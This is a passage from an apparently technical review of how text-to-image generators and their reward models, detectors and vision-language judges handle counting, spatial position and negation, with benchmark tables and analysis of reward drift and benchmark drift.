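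Number and position remain difficult for many generators, though much less so for the best. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports several generators' scores on GenEval, where 1 is perfect. On position, FLUX.1 Dev scores 0.22, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large 0.34, Qwen-Image 0.76, and Nucleus-Image, the model the paper introduces, 0.85. On counting, Qwen-Image scores 0.89 and Nucleus-Image 0.78. These models differ in much more than their text encoders, so we can't credit the improvement to the encoder. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's newest image models.

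Some of the remaining counting errors are the detector's mistakes. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5, a vision-language model, to recheck images that GenEval's detector had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted 35 of the 41 rejected for counting. GenEval has no category for negation, so a high score doesn't show that a generator can handle it.

Some newer image generators partly repeat the problem with CLIP, because their text encoder and their judge come from the same model family. Qwen-Image and one version of FLUX.2 read prompts through a Qwen language model, and the official judge for GenEval 2 is Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from the same family. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), which trains both generators, also reports scores from another developer's judge on the same questions. The generator and the Qwen judge do not necessarily share a gap, since the judge has to inspect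 the picture as well as read the prompt, but their common family makes it unsafe to assume that their errors are independent.

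## Image reward models that cannot count or locate objects

The most widely used image reward models are poor at judging how many objects a picture shows and where the objects are, so they can have the same gaps as the generators they train.

PickScore and HPSv2 are CLIP models fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures. ImageReward started from BLIP, a similar model of images and text. HPSv3, from 2025, started from a much larger vision-language model.

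### One picture and two prompts

Researchers usually test an image reward model by giving it two pictures for the same prompt and checking whether it scores the one people preferred higher. A model can pass this test without being able to count, because the picture with the right number of objects may also be the prettier one.

Su and colleagues therefore keep the picture fixed and change the prompt. The reward model scores a photograph of five apples once with a prompt that says five and once with a prompt that says four, and it passes if the first score is higher. To see what this removes, split the score of picture x under prompt c into two parts:

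r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c)

Here a(x) is the picture's average score over all prompts, which reflects qualities such as lighting and composition, and m(x, c) is the part that depends on how well the picture matches the prompt. When both scores are for the same picture, a(x) cancels and the difference between them depends only on m.

Su and colleagues converted several existing tests of visual understanding to this format. WhatsUp and CV-Relation test judging the position of objects, and CV-Count and CountBench test counting them. Random guessing would score 50% on each. The first column of numbers shows how often each model predicts people's choices between pictures in ImageRewardDB, a standard set of human preferences.

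| Model | Human preferences | WhatsUp | CV-Relation | CV-Count | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 48.9% | 53.5% | 57.8% | 82.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 55.6% | 63.4% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 50.6% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 73.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 50.0% | 48.9% | 56.2% | 79.9% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 79.1% | 62.7% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (no preference training) | 56.6% | 97.0% | 89.2% | 70.5% | 85.9% |

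The first four models are close to chance on position and only slightly better on CV-Count. They do better on CountBench, where CLIP scores 82.6%. This may be partly because CountBench uses captioned web images, the kind of data CLIP was trained on. Even so, the models are somewhat sensitive to number. They are also good at detecting when a prompt mentions an object that isn't in the picture, with scores between 82% and 96%.

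A reward model that scores near chance on this test may still be useful for training. The test's format cancels any bias toward certain pictures, but not a bias toward certain prompts. A reward model that always scores "on the left" well above "on the right" would get about 50%, even if its scores also depended slightly on where the object was. In training, the generator draws several pictures for the same prompt, so the bias toward certain prompts cancels and the small differences due to position can still have an effect.

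### What preference training removes

HPSv3 is much better at judging position than the older reward models, but worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model that Su and colleagues treat as its starting point. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a scorer by asking it whether the picture was a good image of the prompt and taking the probability it gave to "yes". Compared with this scorer, HPSv3 predicts people's choices about 10 points better but does 11.0 points worse on WhatsUp, 7.8 points worse on CV-Count, and 16.6 points worse on Winoground, a test whose captions put the same things in different arrangements.

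Preference training may not explain all of these differences. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025, *HPSv3*) built their model on Qwen2-VL-7B, an earlier version, so some of the difference could have existed before they trained it.

For a cleaner comparison, Su and colleagues also trained a smaller vision-language model, Qwen3-2B, on about 120,000 preference pairs from ImageRewardDB. The last row of the table shows the remedy that worked, which the next part describes.

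| Version of Qwen3-2B | Human preferences | WhatsUp | CV-Relation | CV-Count | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.3% | 91.2% | 87.3% | 60.4% | 82.8% |
| Trained on preferences only | 66.3% | 73.2% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 82.9% |
| Trained on preferences and shared-image pairs | 66.3% | 92.2% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 90.2% |

Preference training alone lowered the model's score by 18 points on WhatsUp and about 8 on CV-Relation, but it hardly changed counting. A second vision-language model, SmolVLM2, showed the same pattern. Its score fell from 76.4% to 59.8% on WhatsUp, but only from 62.6% to 59.3% on CV-Count. These results are good evidence that preference training can create a gap in locating objects, but much weaker evidence that it does so in counting, where the base models already struggled with one of the two tests.

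The cause is probably the way preference pairs mix style with correctness. Ma and colleagues asked their annotators to consider aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and to express all of this in a single choice. If w is the picture people preferred and l the other one, the difference between their scores is

d = [a(w) − a(l)] + [m(w, c) − m(l, c)]

Training minimises −log σ(d), where d is the reward model's score for the preferred picture minus its score for the other. Each pair pushes d upwards with strength 1 − σ(d), which is 0.5 at the start, when d is zero. Suppose the reward model then learns to recognise the prettier picture, and style alone raises d to 3. The push drops to about 0.05, a tenth of what it was. If the prettier picture also has the right number of apples, the reward model now learns almost nothing about counting from that pair.

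More pairs of the same kind don't solve this problem. Ma and colleagues used over a million. They kept only pairs on which their annotators strongly agreed, which probably favours pairs with an obvious difference in quality over pairs in which one picture is missing an apple.

### Three remedies that failed and one that worked

Su and colleagues first tried to preserve the base model's visual understanding by changing less of the model. Their standard procedure updates the last nine layers of the language model. They compared this with updating only the last four, and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. These versions kept slightly more visual understanding, but still far less than the base model, and they predicted preferences less well. Versions saved early in training did worse than later ones, so training for too long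 doesn't explain the loss of visual understanding.

Next they averaged the weights of the base model and the trained model, in proportions 1 − λ and λ. In other settings, this can preserve the abilities of both models. Here the unmerged trained model still predicted preferences best. The merged models scored lower on visual understanding than linear interpolation between the two original models' scores would predict, especially when λ was small.

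The third attempt changed how the model produces its score. A standard reward model has a new output layer that turns the network's internal state into a number. Su and colleagues left out this layer, used the probability of "yes" as the score, and trained it directly on the preference pairs. The model kept most of its visual understanding but was about 2 points worse at predicting preferences. One likely reason is that two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so the model's confidence in a choice can never exceed σ(1), or about 73%.

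Training on the same preferences did much less damage when the model kept its usual way of answering, so a standard reward model may still detect position without using it in the score. Testing its underlying network on the original yes-or-no questions would show whether it does.

The remedy that worked was adding training pairs that share a picture and differ in the prompt, which Su and colleagues call CrossPairs. These preference pairs have the same form as the test, so a(x) cancels and the reward model can't reduce its training loss by learning about style. Su and colleagues made about 37,000 of them from existing datasets by changing a count by one, reversing a relation such as "above", or swapping the attributes of two objects. CrossPairs made up a little under a quarter of the training data, and the rest were ordinary preference pairs.

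The new pairs restored accuracy on WhatsUp and raised CV-Count well above the base model's level, with no loss in predicting preferences. CV-Relation fell a further 4 points. Part of the overall improvement came from the extra material rather than its format. Supplying the same material as ordinary questions and answers raised average visual understanding from 78.4% to 82.2%, compared with 85.3% for shared-image pairs.

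The new pairs also helped when the reward model compared two generated pictures for one prompt, as it does in training. On MJ-Bench, where people have labelled which picture fits the prompt better, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting and from 67.1% to 75.0% on position. But HPSv3 seems to do about as well on this test overall. *HPSv3++* (2026), which introduces a successor to HPSv3, reports 69.0% for HPSv3, while Su and colleagues' model scores 68.0%. The two papers may have run the test differently, but HPSv3's disadvantage on fixed pictures doesn't clearly carry over to pairs of generated ones.

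### Did the reward model limit the generator?

Su and colleagues used their reward model to select images and to train generators, and scored the results on GenEval. Their model beat the other reward models by an average of 4.0 percentage points under best-of-N and 5.5 under reinforcement learning. Its lead over the strongest competitor was smaller. With 50 images to choose from, it reached 64.5% against 62.4% on the generator SD-Turbo, and 78.1% against 75.7% on FLUX.1-Schnell.

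*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) gives another ranking of reward models, based on selecting the best of four pictures on GenEval. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates pictures, came first, followed by ImageReward and then HPS. Both rankings are only suggestive. The reward models differ in size, base model and preference data, so we can't attribute the results to a gap in their ability to count or locate objects.

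A version of Su and colleagues' reward model trained on preferences alone, without shared-image pairs, did only slightly worse than the full model under best-of-N, and not in every case. Under reinforcement learning, the difference was large. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 61.5% with the full model, but with the preference-only version its score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. A second generator, SANA, reached about 56% with the full model and didn't improve with the preference-only version.

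In reinforcement learning, a small preference for the wrong pictures can accumulate over many updates, whereas best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged. According to the reward-odds formula derived earlier, the score would not have changed if the rewards had not depended on correctness, so a fall suggests that some wrong pictures received higher rewards than right ones. However, the training prompts came from ordinary users rather than from GenEval, so a change in style could have caused part of the fall.

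This is fairly strong evidence that weaknesses in the reward model limited reinforcement learning. It is less clear that counting and position were the weaknesses responsible, because the reward model also learned from the shared-image pairs to match colours and other attributes to objects. Su and colleagues tested the trained versions of Stable Diffusion on a second benchmark, T2I-CompBench, with separate prompts for colour, position and number. Their reward model had its clearest advantage on position and number, as we'd expect if those gaps had mattered.

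Su and colleagues also started from an unusually weak generator, because they turned off *classifier-free guidance*, a standard setting that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) tested the same generator before any training, and it scored 28% on GenEval without guidance and 63% with it. So the 61.5% that Su and colleagues reached through training is about what a user could already get by turning guidance on. The better reward model helped the generator recover something it could already do, but the experiment doesn't show that a better reward model would improve a generator with its normal settings.

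### Counting and placement under other rewards

Savani and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with guidance on, using PickScore as the reward. Counting rose from 50% to 64% with a standard algorithm and to 70% with their own. Position stayed at 24% with the standard algorithm and rose to 29% with theirs. This fits the earlier results, since PickScore gets 74% on CountBench and is near chance on both position tests.

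Without guidance, training with the same reward raised the position score from 5% to 21%, still below the 24% that guidance gives without training. So a reward that measures position poorly can still improve it when the pictures start out bad, presumably because they become more coherent overall.

A larger improvement under CLIP is harder to explain. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained the generator Show-o with CLIP as the reward. Show-o's counting score rose from 49% to 69% and its position score from 11% to 35%. A picture must contain both objects for their positions to be correct, and Show-o's score for drawing two objects rose from 52% to 90%. If that had been the only change, we'd expect the position score to reach roughly 19% (0.11 × 0.90/0.52). Some of the remaining gain may come from CLIP, which could give a weak but useful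 signal about position when it compares pictures for the same prompt.

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the reward while keeping the training framework the same. Its own reward came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model that wrote ten criteria for each prompt, such as the number of objects, and marked each picture as passing or failing each one. The table shows GenEval scores for two generators, built on language models with 3.8 billion and 0.5 billion parameters.

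| Reward | Counting, larger generator | Position, larger generator | Counting, smaller generator | Position, smaller generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 72.0% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| CLIPScore | 52.5% | 77.3% | 27.5% | 38.3% |
| HPSv2 | 51.3% | 76.8% | 24.4% | 38.8% |
| UnifiedReward | 41.6% | 81.5% | 26.6% | 40.5% |
| o4-mini with criteria | 61.3% | 82.8% | 24.7% | 48.3% |

GenEval's counting score is based on 320 pictures, so differences of a few points could be chance. Under the o4-mini reward, the larger generator's gain of almost 16 points in counting and the smaller generator's gain in position are both much larger than that. The corresponding gains under CLIPScore and HPSv2 were less than half as large. These results support the view that a reward model's gap limits the generator, but they also show that a generator can sometimes improve under a reward model that has the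 gap. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) goes further, with a reward model trained only to judge spatial relations.

Longer training can undo early gains. *HPSv3++* compared training runs that differed only in the reward model. With HPSv3, the GenEval score of FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.870 to 0.893 by step 200 and then fell to 0.825 by step 500, while an automatic measure of its images' aesthetic quality kept rising. With the new reward model, trained on separate human labels for aesthetics and for following the prompt, the GenEval score ended at 0.903. The score of SDXL, an older generator, fell with both reward models, though less with the new one. The GenEval scores in these experiments are unusually high for such image generators, so only the direction of the changes is informative.

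HPSv3 judges position fairly well, so failing to detect errors doesn't fully explain its decline. A reward model can distinguish a correct image from an incorrect one and still give the difference too little weight. The generator then gains more reward from a popular style than it loses by getting the prompt wrong. *DiT-Reward* (2026) describes the same drift towards favoured styles under both HPSv3 and its own reward model.

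*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in the image generator Janus-Pro. Training it on HPS made its pictures more attractive by automatic measures, but they contained the requested objects in the requested arrangement less often. Training it with an object detector as the reward had the opposite effect, and combining the two rewards helped only partly.

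A generator may not learn to count even when its reward checks the exact number of objects. *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to revise its own pictures, using a checker that required the exact number of objects. Over 1,000 updates, the model's GenEval score for position rose from 55% to 89%, but its counting score stayed at 67.5%. The model had learned to add, remove and move objects, but these edits didn't reliably produce the right number. Feng and colleagues' smaller generator also didn't improve at counting with the o4-mini reward.

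Counting errors can grow even without a reward model. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium directly on example pictures for counting and for position. The training loss fell steadily on both tasks, but while the generator got better at placing objects, it got worse at drawing the right number.

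## Vision-language models and detectors as judges of generated images

If a reward model can't count, its developer can replace it with an overseer that can, such as a general-purpose vision-language model, an object detector or both. The best vision-language models of late 2026 count and locate objects in generated pictures well. Smaller models, which are cheap enough to score every picture during training, still judge position and depth badly unless they have tools, and detectors also make errors.

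### What current models can see

Saxon et al. (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, found that metrics built on vision-language models did not significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on a hard set of real generator mistakes.

By February 2026 the best models were far ahead. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* reports a test with 365 pairs of pictures. For each pair, GPT-5 wrote a prompt with several spatial relations and a second version with one to three of them changed, an image generator drew both, and people checked the results. Each model being tested then picked the picture that it judged to match the first prompt. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2.1 were right 46% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing, and HPSv3 reached 65%. Qwen2.5-VL scored between 60% and 76%, depending on its size. GPT-5 scored 89% and Gemini 2.5 Pro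 95%.

The researchers also trained the smallest of these Qwen models, with 7 billion parameters, on 80,000 pairs made by the same procedure as the test pairs. The resulting reward model, SpatialScore, got 96% on the test, up from 60%. The test therefore favors SpatialScore, but the result shows that a small model can learn to judge spatial relations.

*Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a larger test, with 5,572 pairs. Each pair again has one picture that fits the prompt and one that departs from it in one respect. In the table, "position" means left, right, above or below; "depth" means which object is nearer; and "occlusion" means which object hides another.

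| Model | Counting | Position | Depth | Occlusion | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.3% | 48.1% | 58.3% | 67.7% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.6% | 67.1% | 68.5% | 70.8% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.7% | 63.3% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 99.1% | 74.7% | 87.0% | 86.2% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 84.6% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.2% | 97.5% | 91.7% | 87.7% | 96.7% |

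Counting is close to solved on this test. Accuracy on position and depth improved very quickly, with Gemini Flash going from 63% to 97.5% on position between two versions released in the same year. But a model can have high overall accuracy, shown in the last column, and still have large weaknesses, because most of the pairs test simpler things, such as whether an object is present or has the right colour. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, is right on 88% of all pairs but close to chance on occlusion.

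Small differences between these figures mean little. The position category seems to hold only 79 pairs, since every figure in its column is a multiple of 1/79. The test may also be easier than a judge's usual work, because Tan and colleagues kept a pair only if a large Qwen model confirmed that one picture met the prompt and the other broke it in the intended way. This filter excluded pairs that the Qwen model misread.

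### Judges that fail where generators fail

A judge can do well on average and still miss the particular mistakes that generators make. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts to provoke 27 kinds of failure, ran them through five open image generators, and asked people to label each image as right or wrong. In their automatic judge, the language model Llama 3 turns the prompt into a question, the vision-language model Molmo answers it from the image, and Llama 3 then compares the answer with the prompt.

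This judge matched human judgments 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, a common metric that uses the probability a vision-language model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that vision-language models fail at many of the same things as image generators, though less often. The judges often missed distorted human bodies and sometimes dismissed them as optical illusions. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, weaker than the best in the table above.

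The wording of the question was part of the problem. For some kinds of failure, a vision-language model did worse when it also saw the original prompt, because it was more likely to confirm what the prompt said. The *FineGRAIN* judge therefore uses questions like "How many bananas are there?", which require the model to produce a number instead of simply agreeing that there are three.

Hayes and colleagues report near-human agreement on counting, but this is weak evidence that the judge can count. All five generators failed every main counting prompt, so a judge that rejected every picture regardless of content would have agreed with people perfectly. A test of counting also needs pictures with the right number of objects.

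### The tree and the bench

A vision-language model can give two images the same score even when its answers to a specific question distinguish them. In *AlphaGRPO*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two pictures for the prompt "A tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". The tree hides part of the bench only in the second picture. The researchers asked Qwen3-VL-30B to rate each picture from 0 to 10, and both scored 0.848 after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. They then asked "Does the tree partially hide the bench?" and measured the probability the model assigned to "Yes", which was 0.592 for the first picture and 0.914 for the second.

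The second result shows that the model can perceive the relation in this pair, since its answer depends on which picture it sees. The request for an overall rating didn't elicit this ability, so we might wrongly conclude from the ratings alone that the model lacks it.

The difference has a large effect on training. Suppose 30% of a generator's pictures have the tree in the right place, and all right and wrong pictures score like these two. With β = 0.1, the odds formula derived earlier implies that training on the overall rating leaves the share at 30%, while training on the question about the relation raises it to about 91%. This gain depends on using the probability of "yes" as the reward. That probability is above one half for both pictures, so a judge that simply answered "yes" or "no" would most likely approve both.

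Huang and colleagues changed both the question and the way of reading the answer at once. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the effects of these changes. It compares three ways of using the same Qwen3-VL model, measuring how often each scored a picture that people judged correct above one they judged incorrect.

| Method | Questions | Reading of the answer | Correct picture scores higher |
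|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | One, about the whole prompt | Probability | 92.4% |
| TIFA | One per detail | Right or wrong | 91.6% |
| Soft-TIFA | One per detail | Probability | 94.5% |

Asking separate questions improved results by about 2 points when the method used probabilities, and using probabilities improved them by about 3 points when it asked separate questions. Both effects are much smaller than in the bench example, which Huang and colleagues chose as an illustration.

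The test by Tan and colleagues also suggests that the question matters, and that a judge probably does better when it checks for a named mistake than when it has to find one. The Qwen model that filtered their pairs had confirmed the intended mistake in every pair it kept. But what appears to be the same model was right on only 67% of the position pairs when it had to choose between the two pictures without a hint about the difference. Some of this drop is expected, because the filter also kept pairs that the model had judged correctly by luck.

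Huang and colleagues observed something similar in BAGEL, a model that both generates and reads images. They showed it a picture of a hand holding scissors, with a shadow that didn't match. When they asked whether the picture met the request, BAGEL approved it. When they told it that the picture contained mistakes and asked it to identify them, it pointed out the shadow. The second prompt is useful for correcting pictures known to be wrong, but it is risky for grading, since a model told to find mistakes may also report them in a correct picture.

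### GenEval's detector and its drift

A detector doesn't need a well-chosen question. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built their benchmark on Mask2Former, a network that outlines the objects in a picture, names each one and gives a confidence for each. It learned 80 kinds of object from the photographs in MS-COCO. Fixed rules turn its output into a verdict:

- For counting, GenEval keeps the detections with a confidence of at least 0.9 and requires exactly the number in the prompt. The threshold is 0.3 for the other tasks, but at that level the detector reports too many objects when a picture contains several of the same kind.
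- For position, it compares the centres of the two objects' boxes and requires a minimum distance between them, in proportion to their size.
- For colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey and asks CLIP which colour fits best.

As an overseer, GenEval detects some things that CLIPScore misses. On 1,200 images, GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore agreed with annotators 80% of the time overall, but on counting, GenEval's agreement was 22 percentage points higher.

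Ghosh and colleagues also report that the detector can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one, handles clip art poorly, and may include the holes in an object as part of it, which causes errors in the colour check. If a prompt asks for four apples and the detector merges two that overlap, GenEval rejects a correct picture of four and accepts an incorrect picture of five. Kamath and colleagues note that the position rule would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two objects' boxes overlap so much.

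They also checked whether the benchmark still matches human judgement on newer pictures. Three people labelled each picture from eight generators, producing over 23,000 labels. The table shows seven of the generators, roughly from oldest to newest.

| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
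| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores lower than BAGEL on GenEval, but people rated it the best of all the models. Kamath and colleagues call this *benchmark drift* and attribute it to a change in the pictures. MS-COCO images usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When BAGEL generated a dining table in a different style, GenEval's detector did not detect it.

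The difference between the two scores can grow even if the detector hasn't become worse at judging pictures. Suppose it rejects 15% of correct pictures and accepts 15% of incorrect ones, whichever generator made them. A generator that is right 42.5% of the time would then score 44.8%, the score Stable Diffusion 2.1 received, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. One that is right 93.1% of the time would score about 80%, because almost all its pictures are correct and so nearly all the detector's errors are rejections. About 13 of the 17.7 points by which GenEval underrates Gemini could therefore arise with no change in the detector's error rates. The comparison with Qwen-Image is better evidence of drift. People rated the two generators almost equally, but GenEval scored Gemini's pictures 6 points lower, so the detector seems to be less accurate on some styles than others.

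Vision-language judges also become less reliable as newer generators appear. Kamath and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen-VL, released between August 2024 and September 2025, as the model behind VQAScore. Each version ranked pictures from generators older than itself well, but ranked pictures from newer generators less well. Asking separate questions about each detail reduced the decline. An overseer that is adequate for today's policy may therefore have a capability gap with the next one, even if the overseer itself stays the same.

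Researchers still use GenEval, although its maximum score is now hard to interpret. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports scores from the official detector and warns that this detector can penalise images that satisfy the prompt.

Despite its wrong rejections, GenEval should still be able to train a generator to do better on GenEval's own prompts, because with the error rates assumed above it would accept right pictures 70 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But this training can make the generator worse on other tests. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, training FLUX.1-dev with GenEval as the reward raised its accuracy on simple relations in short prompts from 77% to 85%, but lowered it from 76% to 58% in long ones. Tan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in the same way, and its average over seven scores from other benchmarks fell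 from 78.4 to 51.9.

The detector is probably only part of the cause. GenEval's prompts are all short and follow fixed templates, so a generator trained only on them may lose its ability to follow longer prompts, even if every reward is correct.

### Giving the judge a detector

A vision-language model can interpret almost any prompt but may misjudge where objects are, while a detector can locate objects but can't interpret a sentence. Several recent overseers combine the two, which can help because each can tell apart some images that the other can't.

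*SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) checks a generated image against its prompt in three fixed steps. First, a small language model turns the prompt into a list of requirements, such as "five apples" or "the cup is left of the plate". Specialised models then look for the objects, estimate their orientation and depth, and read any text in the image. Finally, Qwen2.5-VL receives the objects' bounding boxes and reasons step by step about whether each relation holds.

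For counting, the reward depends on how far the detected number n is from the requested number n*:

count reward = exp(−|n − n*|)

If the prompt asks for five apples, a picture with five scores 1, a picture with four about 0.37, and a picture with three about 0.14. GenEval would give both wrong pictures zero. With the graded reward, training can still move the model toward the right count when none of the pictures is correct.

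Zhou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards and scored the results on GenEval.

| Reward | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| PickScore | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SpatialReward | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Qwen2.5-VL made the generator worse when it judged the pictures on its own, but it also reasons about relations inside SpatialReward. This suggests it lacked reliable evidence about locations, which the detectors provided. When the researchers removed the detectors, the overall GenEval score fell from 95.2% to 70.3%. Removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered the score by only one point.

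The large gain under ImageReward is hard to reconcile with that model's near-chance results on position in other tests. UnifiedReward did slightly better than SpatialReward on counting, so tools aren't always necessary.

SpatialReward's results also need independent checking. Its detectors differ from GenEval's, but both systems infer position from detected boxes, so a generator could satisfy both with images that people wouldn't accept. Zhou and colleagues compared the reward with human labels on 500 images and found 79% agreement, compared with 68% to 74% for the other rewards they tested. Tan and colleagues later trained the same generator with SpatialReward, and its average over the same seven benchmark scores fell from 78.4 to 77.4. Three of the scores rose by up to 2.5 points, but the score for arranging objects in two dimensions fell from 82.9 to 76.2.

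Tan and colleagues' own system, Spatial Critic, lets the judge choose its tools. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, splits the prompt into separate claims and marks the uncertain ones. If the prompt is for a palm tree in front of a blue umbrella, the model would check that both objects are present, that the umbrella is blue and that the tree is nearer. It can call tools that locate, count and outline objects or estimate depth, and it bases its verdict on the results.

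Before any further training, tools raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 48% to 80% on position pairs, from 58% to 88% on depth, and from 85% to 91% on counting. The researchers then trained the model on 4,389 pairs, rewarding correct verdicts and penalising long ones. Its accuracy on counting rose to 98%, but position and depth gained only 1 to 3 points. Most of the improvement on position and depth therefore came from the evidence the tools supplied, while for counting the judge also had to learn how to use that evidence.

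Spatial Critic also helps when it selects pictures. Tan and colleagues had different judges choose the best of several pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Without selection, 66.6% of the pictures had their objects in the right positions. PickScore, ImageReward and both versions of HPS changed this share by less than 2 percentage points in either direction, much as we'd expect from scorers that can't detect position. Spatial Critic raised the share to 73.3%.

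The effect on training is less clear. With Spatial Critic as the reward, the generator's average over the seven benchmark scores rose from 78.4 to 81.9, but another training method that used GenEval 2's questions reached 82.3. Spatial Critic scored higher, at 83.9, only when the researchers also ordered the prompts from basic skills to harder combinations. Qwen3-VL-235B graded these pictures and may have missed some errors, since it was right on only two thirds of the position pairs.

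*EPIC* uses a similar combination to repair pictures instead of training the generator. It checks each requirement separately and labels it satisfied, violated or uncertain. If the tools keep rejecting a picture, a vision-language model can overrule them on colours or some relations, but never on counts or on left and right. The system then edits the picture or draws a new one, depending on the unmet requirements. This raised the GenEval 2 score of one FLUX.2 generator from 34% to 71%, using an average of about 14 pictures per prompt. Drawing 32 pictures and choosing the best by a single score reached only 42%. Part of the advantage comes from editing, which that method doesn't allow.

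### Models that grade their own pictures

A *unified multimodal model* uses much of the same network to generate pictures and to answer questions about them, so it can act as its own overseer. Drawing and reading a picture are different tasks, so the model won't necessarily have the same gaps in both, although this arrangement seems the most likely to produce shared gaps. A model that can't reliably draw five apples may still recognise that a finished picture has only four. Self-grading can help in that case, but not if the model also confuses four with five when it reads the picture.

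*SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BAGEL. The model generates pictures, and a separate segmentation model outlines the objects in them. BAGEL's reading side then gives each object a score between −1 and 1, with a written reason, and gives the whole picture a score between 0 and 1. Training multiplies the two scores, reinforcing the parts of the picture where the product is positive and pushing the generator away from those where it is negative. The reading side stays frozen, so the model can't raise its reward by grading more leniently.

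Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate via Understanding*, use a simpler reward, which they call GvU, in a model named X-Omni. After drawing a picture, the model looks at it and computes how probable it finds the original prompt. For a prompt of L tokens, the reward is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

reward = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

Each probability depends on the picture and the preceding tokens. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of five apples", with one token per word, and the model gives "five" a probability of 0.6 when the picture shows five apples and 0.2 when it shows four. If the other probabilities stay the same, the correct picture's reward is higher by a factor of 3^(1/5), or about 1.25. In a prompt with twenty tokens the factor would be only 1.06, and small differences in the other tokens' probabilities could easily outweigh it. If the model can't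 tell the two pictures apart, the factor is 1.

The table shows how both methods changed counting and position on GenEval, which uses a detector outside the model.

| Model | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| BAGEL trained on its own pictures without scores | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| BAGEL with SRUM | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| X-Omni | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| X-Omni with GvU | 0.74 | 0.61 |

The gains under GvU are large, so X-Omni must have been able to read some differences in number and position that it didn't reliably draw. Because Pan and colleagues don't freeze the reading side, the reward could also have risen through more lenient grading, but that wouldn't have improved the detector's verdicts.

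SRUM's gains are much smaller. Counting rose by 2 points, or about six pictures out of 320, which could be chance, and position scores were no better than the original model's. BAGEL started higher, so it had less room to improve. Its reading side may also be a weak judge of position, or the grading instructions may not get it to report the errors it can see. The scissors example makes the last explanation plausible, since BAGEL approved a faulty picture until Huang and colleagues told it to look for mistakes.

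SRUM looks better on T2I-CompBench, whose training prompts Jin and colleagues used. With a Qwen2.5-VL model as judge, BAGEL's score for number rose from 70.4 to 78.5 and its score for spatial relations from 81.5 to 86.9. With the benchmark's older automatic metrics, the gain in spatial relations was only about 2 points. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to those metrics, which often ignore how words relate. They may be right, but the Qwen judge could also share some of BAGEL's errors. BAGEL's own scores correlated with that judge's more strongly than a larger Qwen model's scores did (0.58 against 0.43). Jin and colleagues take this as a reason self-grading works, but agreement between two models doesn't show that either counted correctly.

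## Negation in image encoders and language models

When a generator and its scorer share a weakness, failing to handle negation can do more damage than failing to count. A scorer that ignores the "no" in "a street with no cars" tends to score pictures with cars higher, because the prompt mentions cars. Ignoring the number in "five apples" does not by itself make a scorer rate four apples above five.

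### How a score can reward the forbidden object

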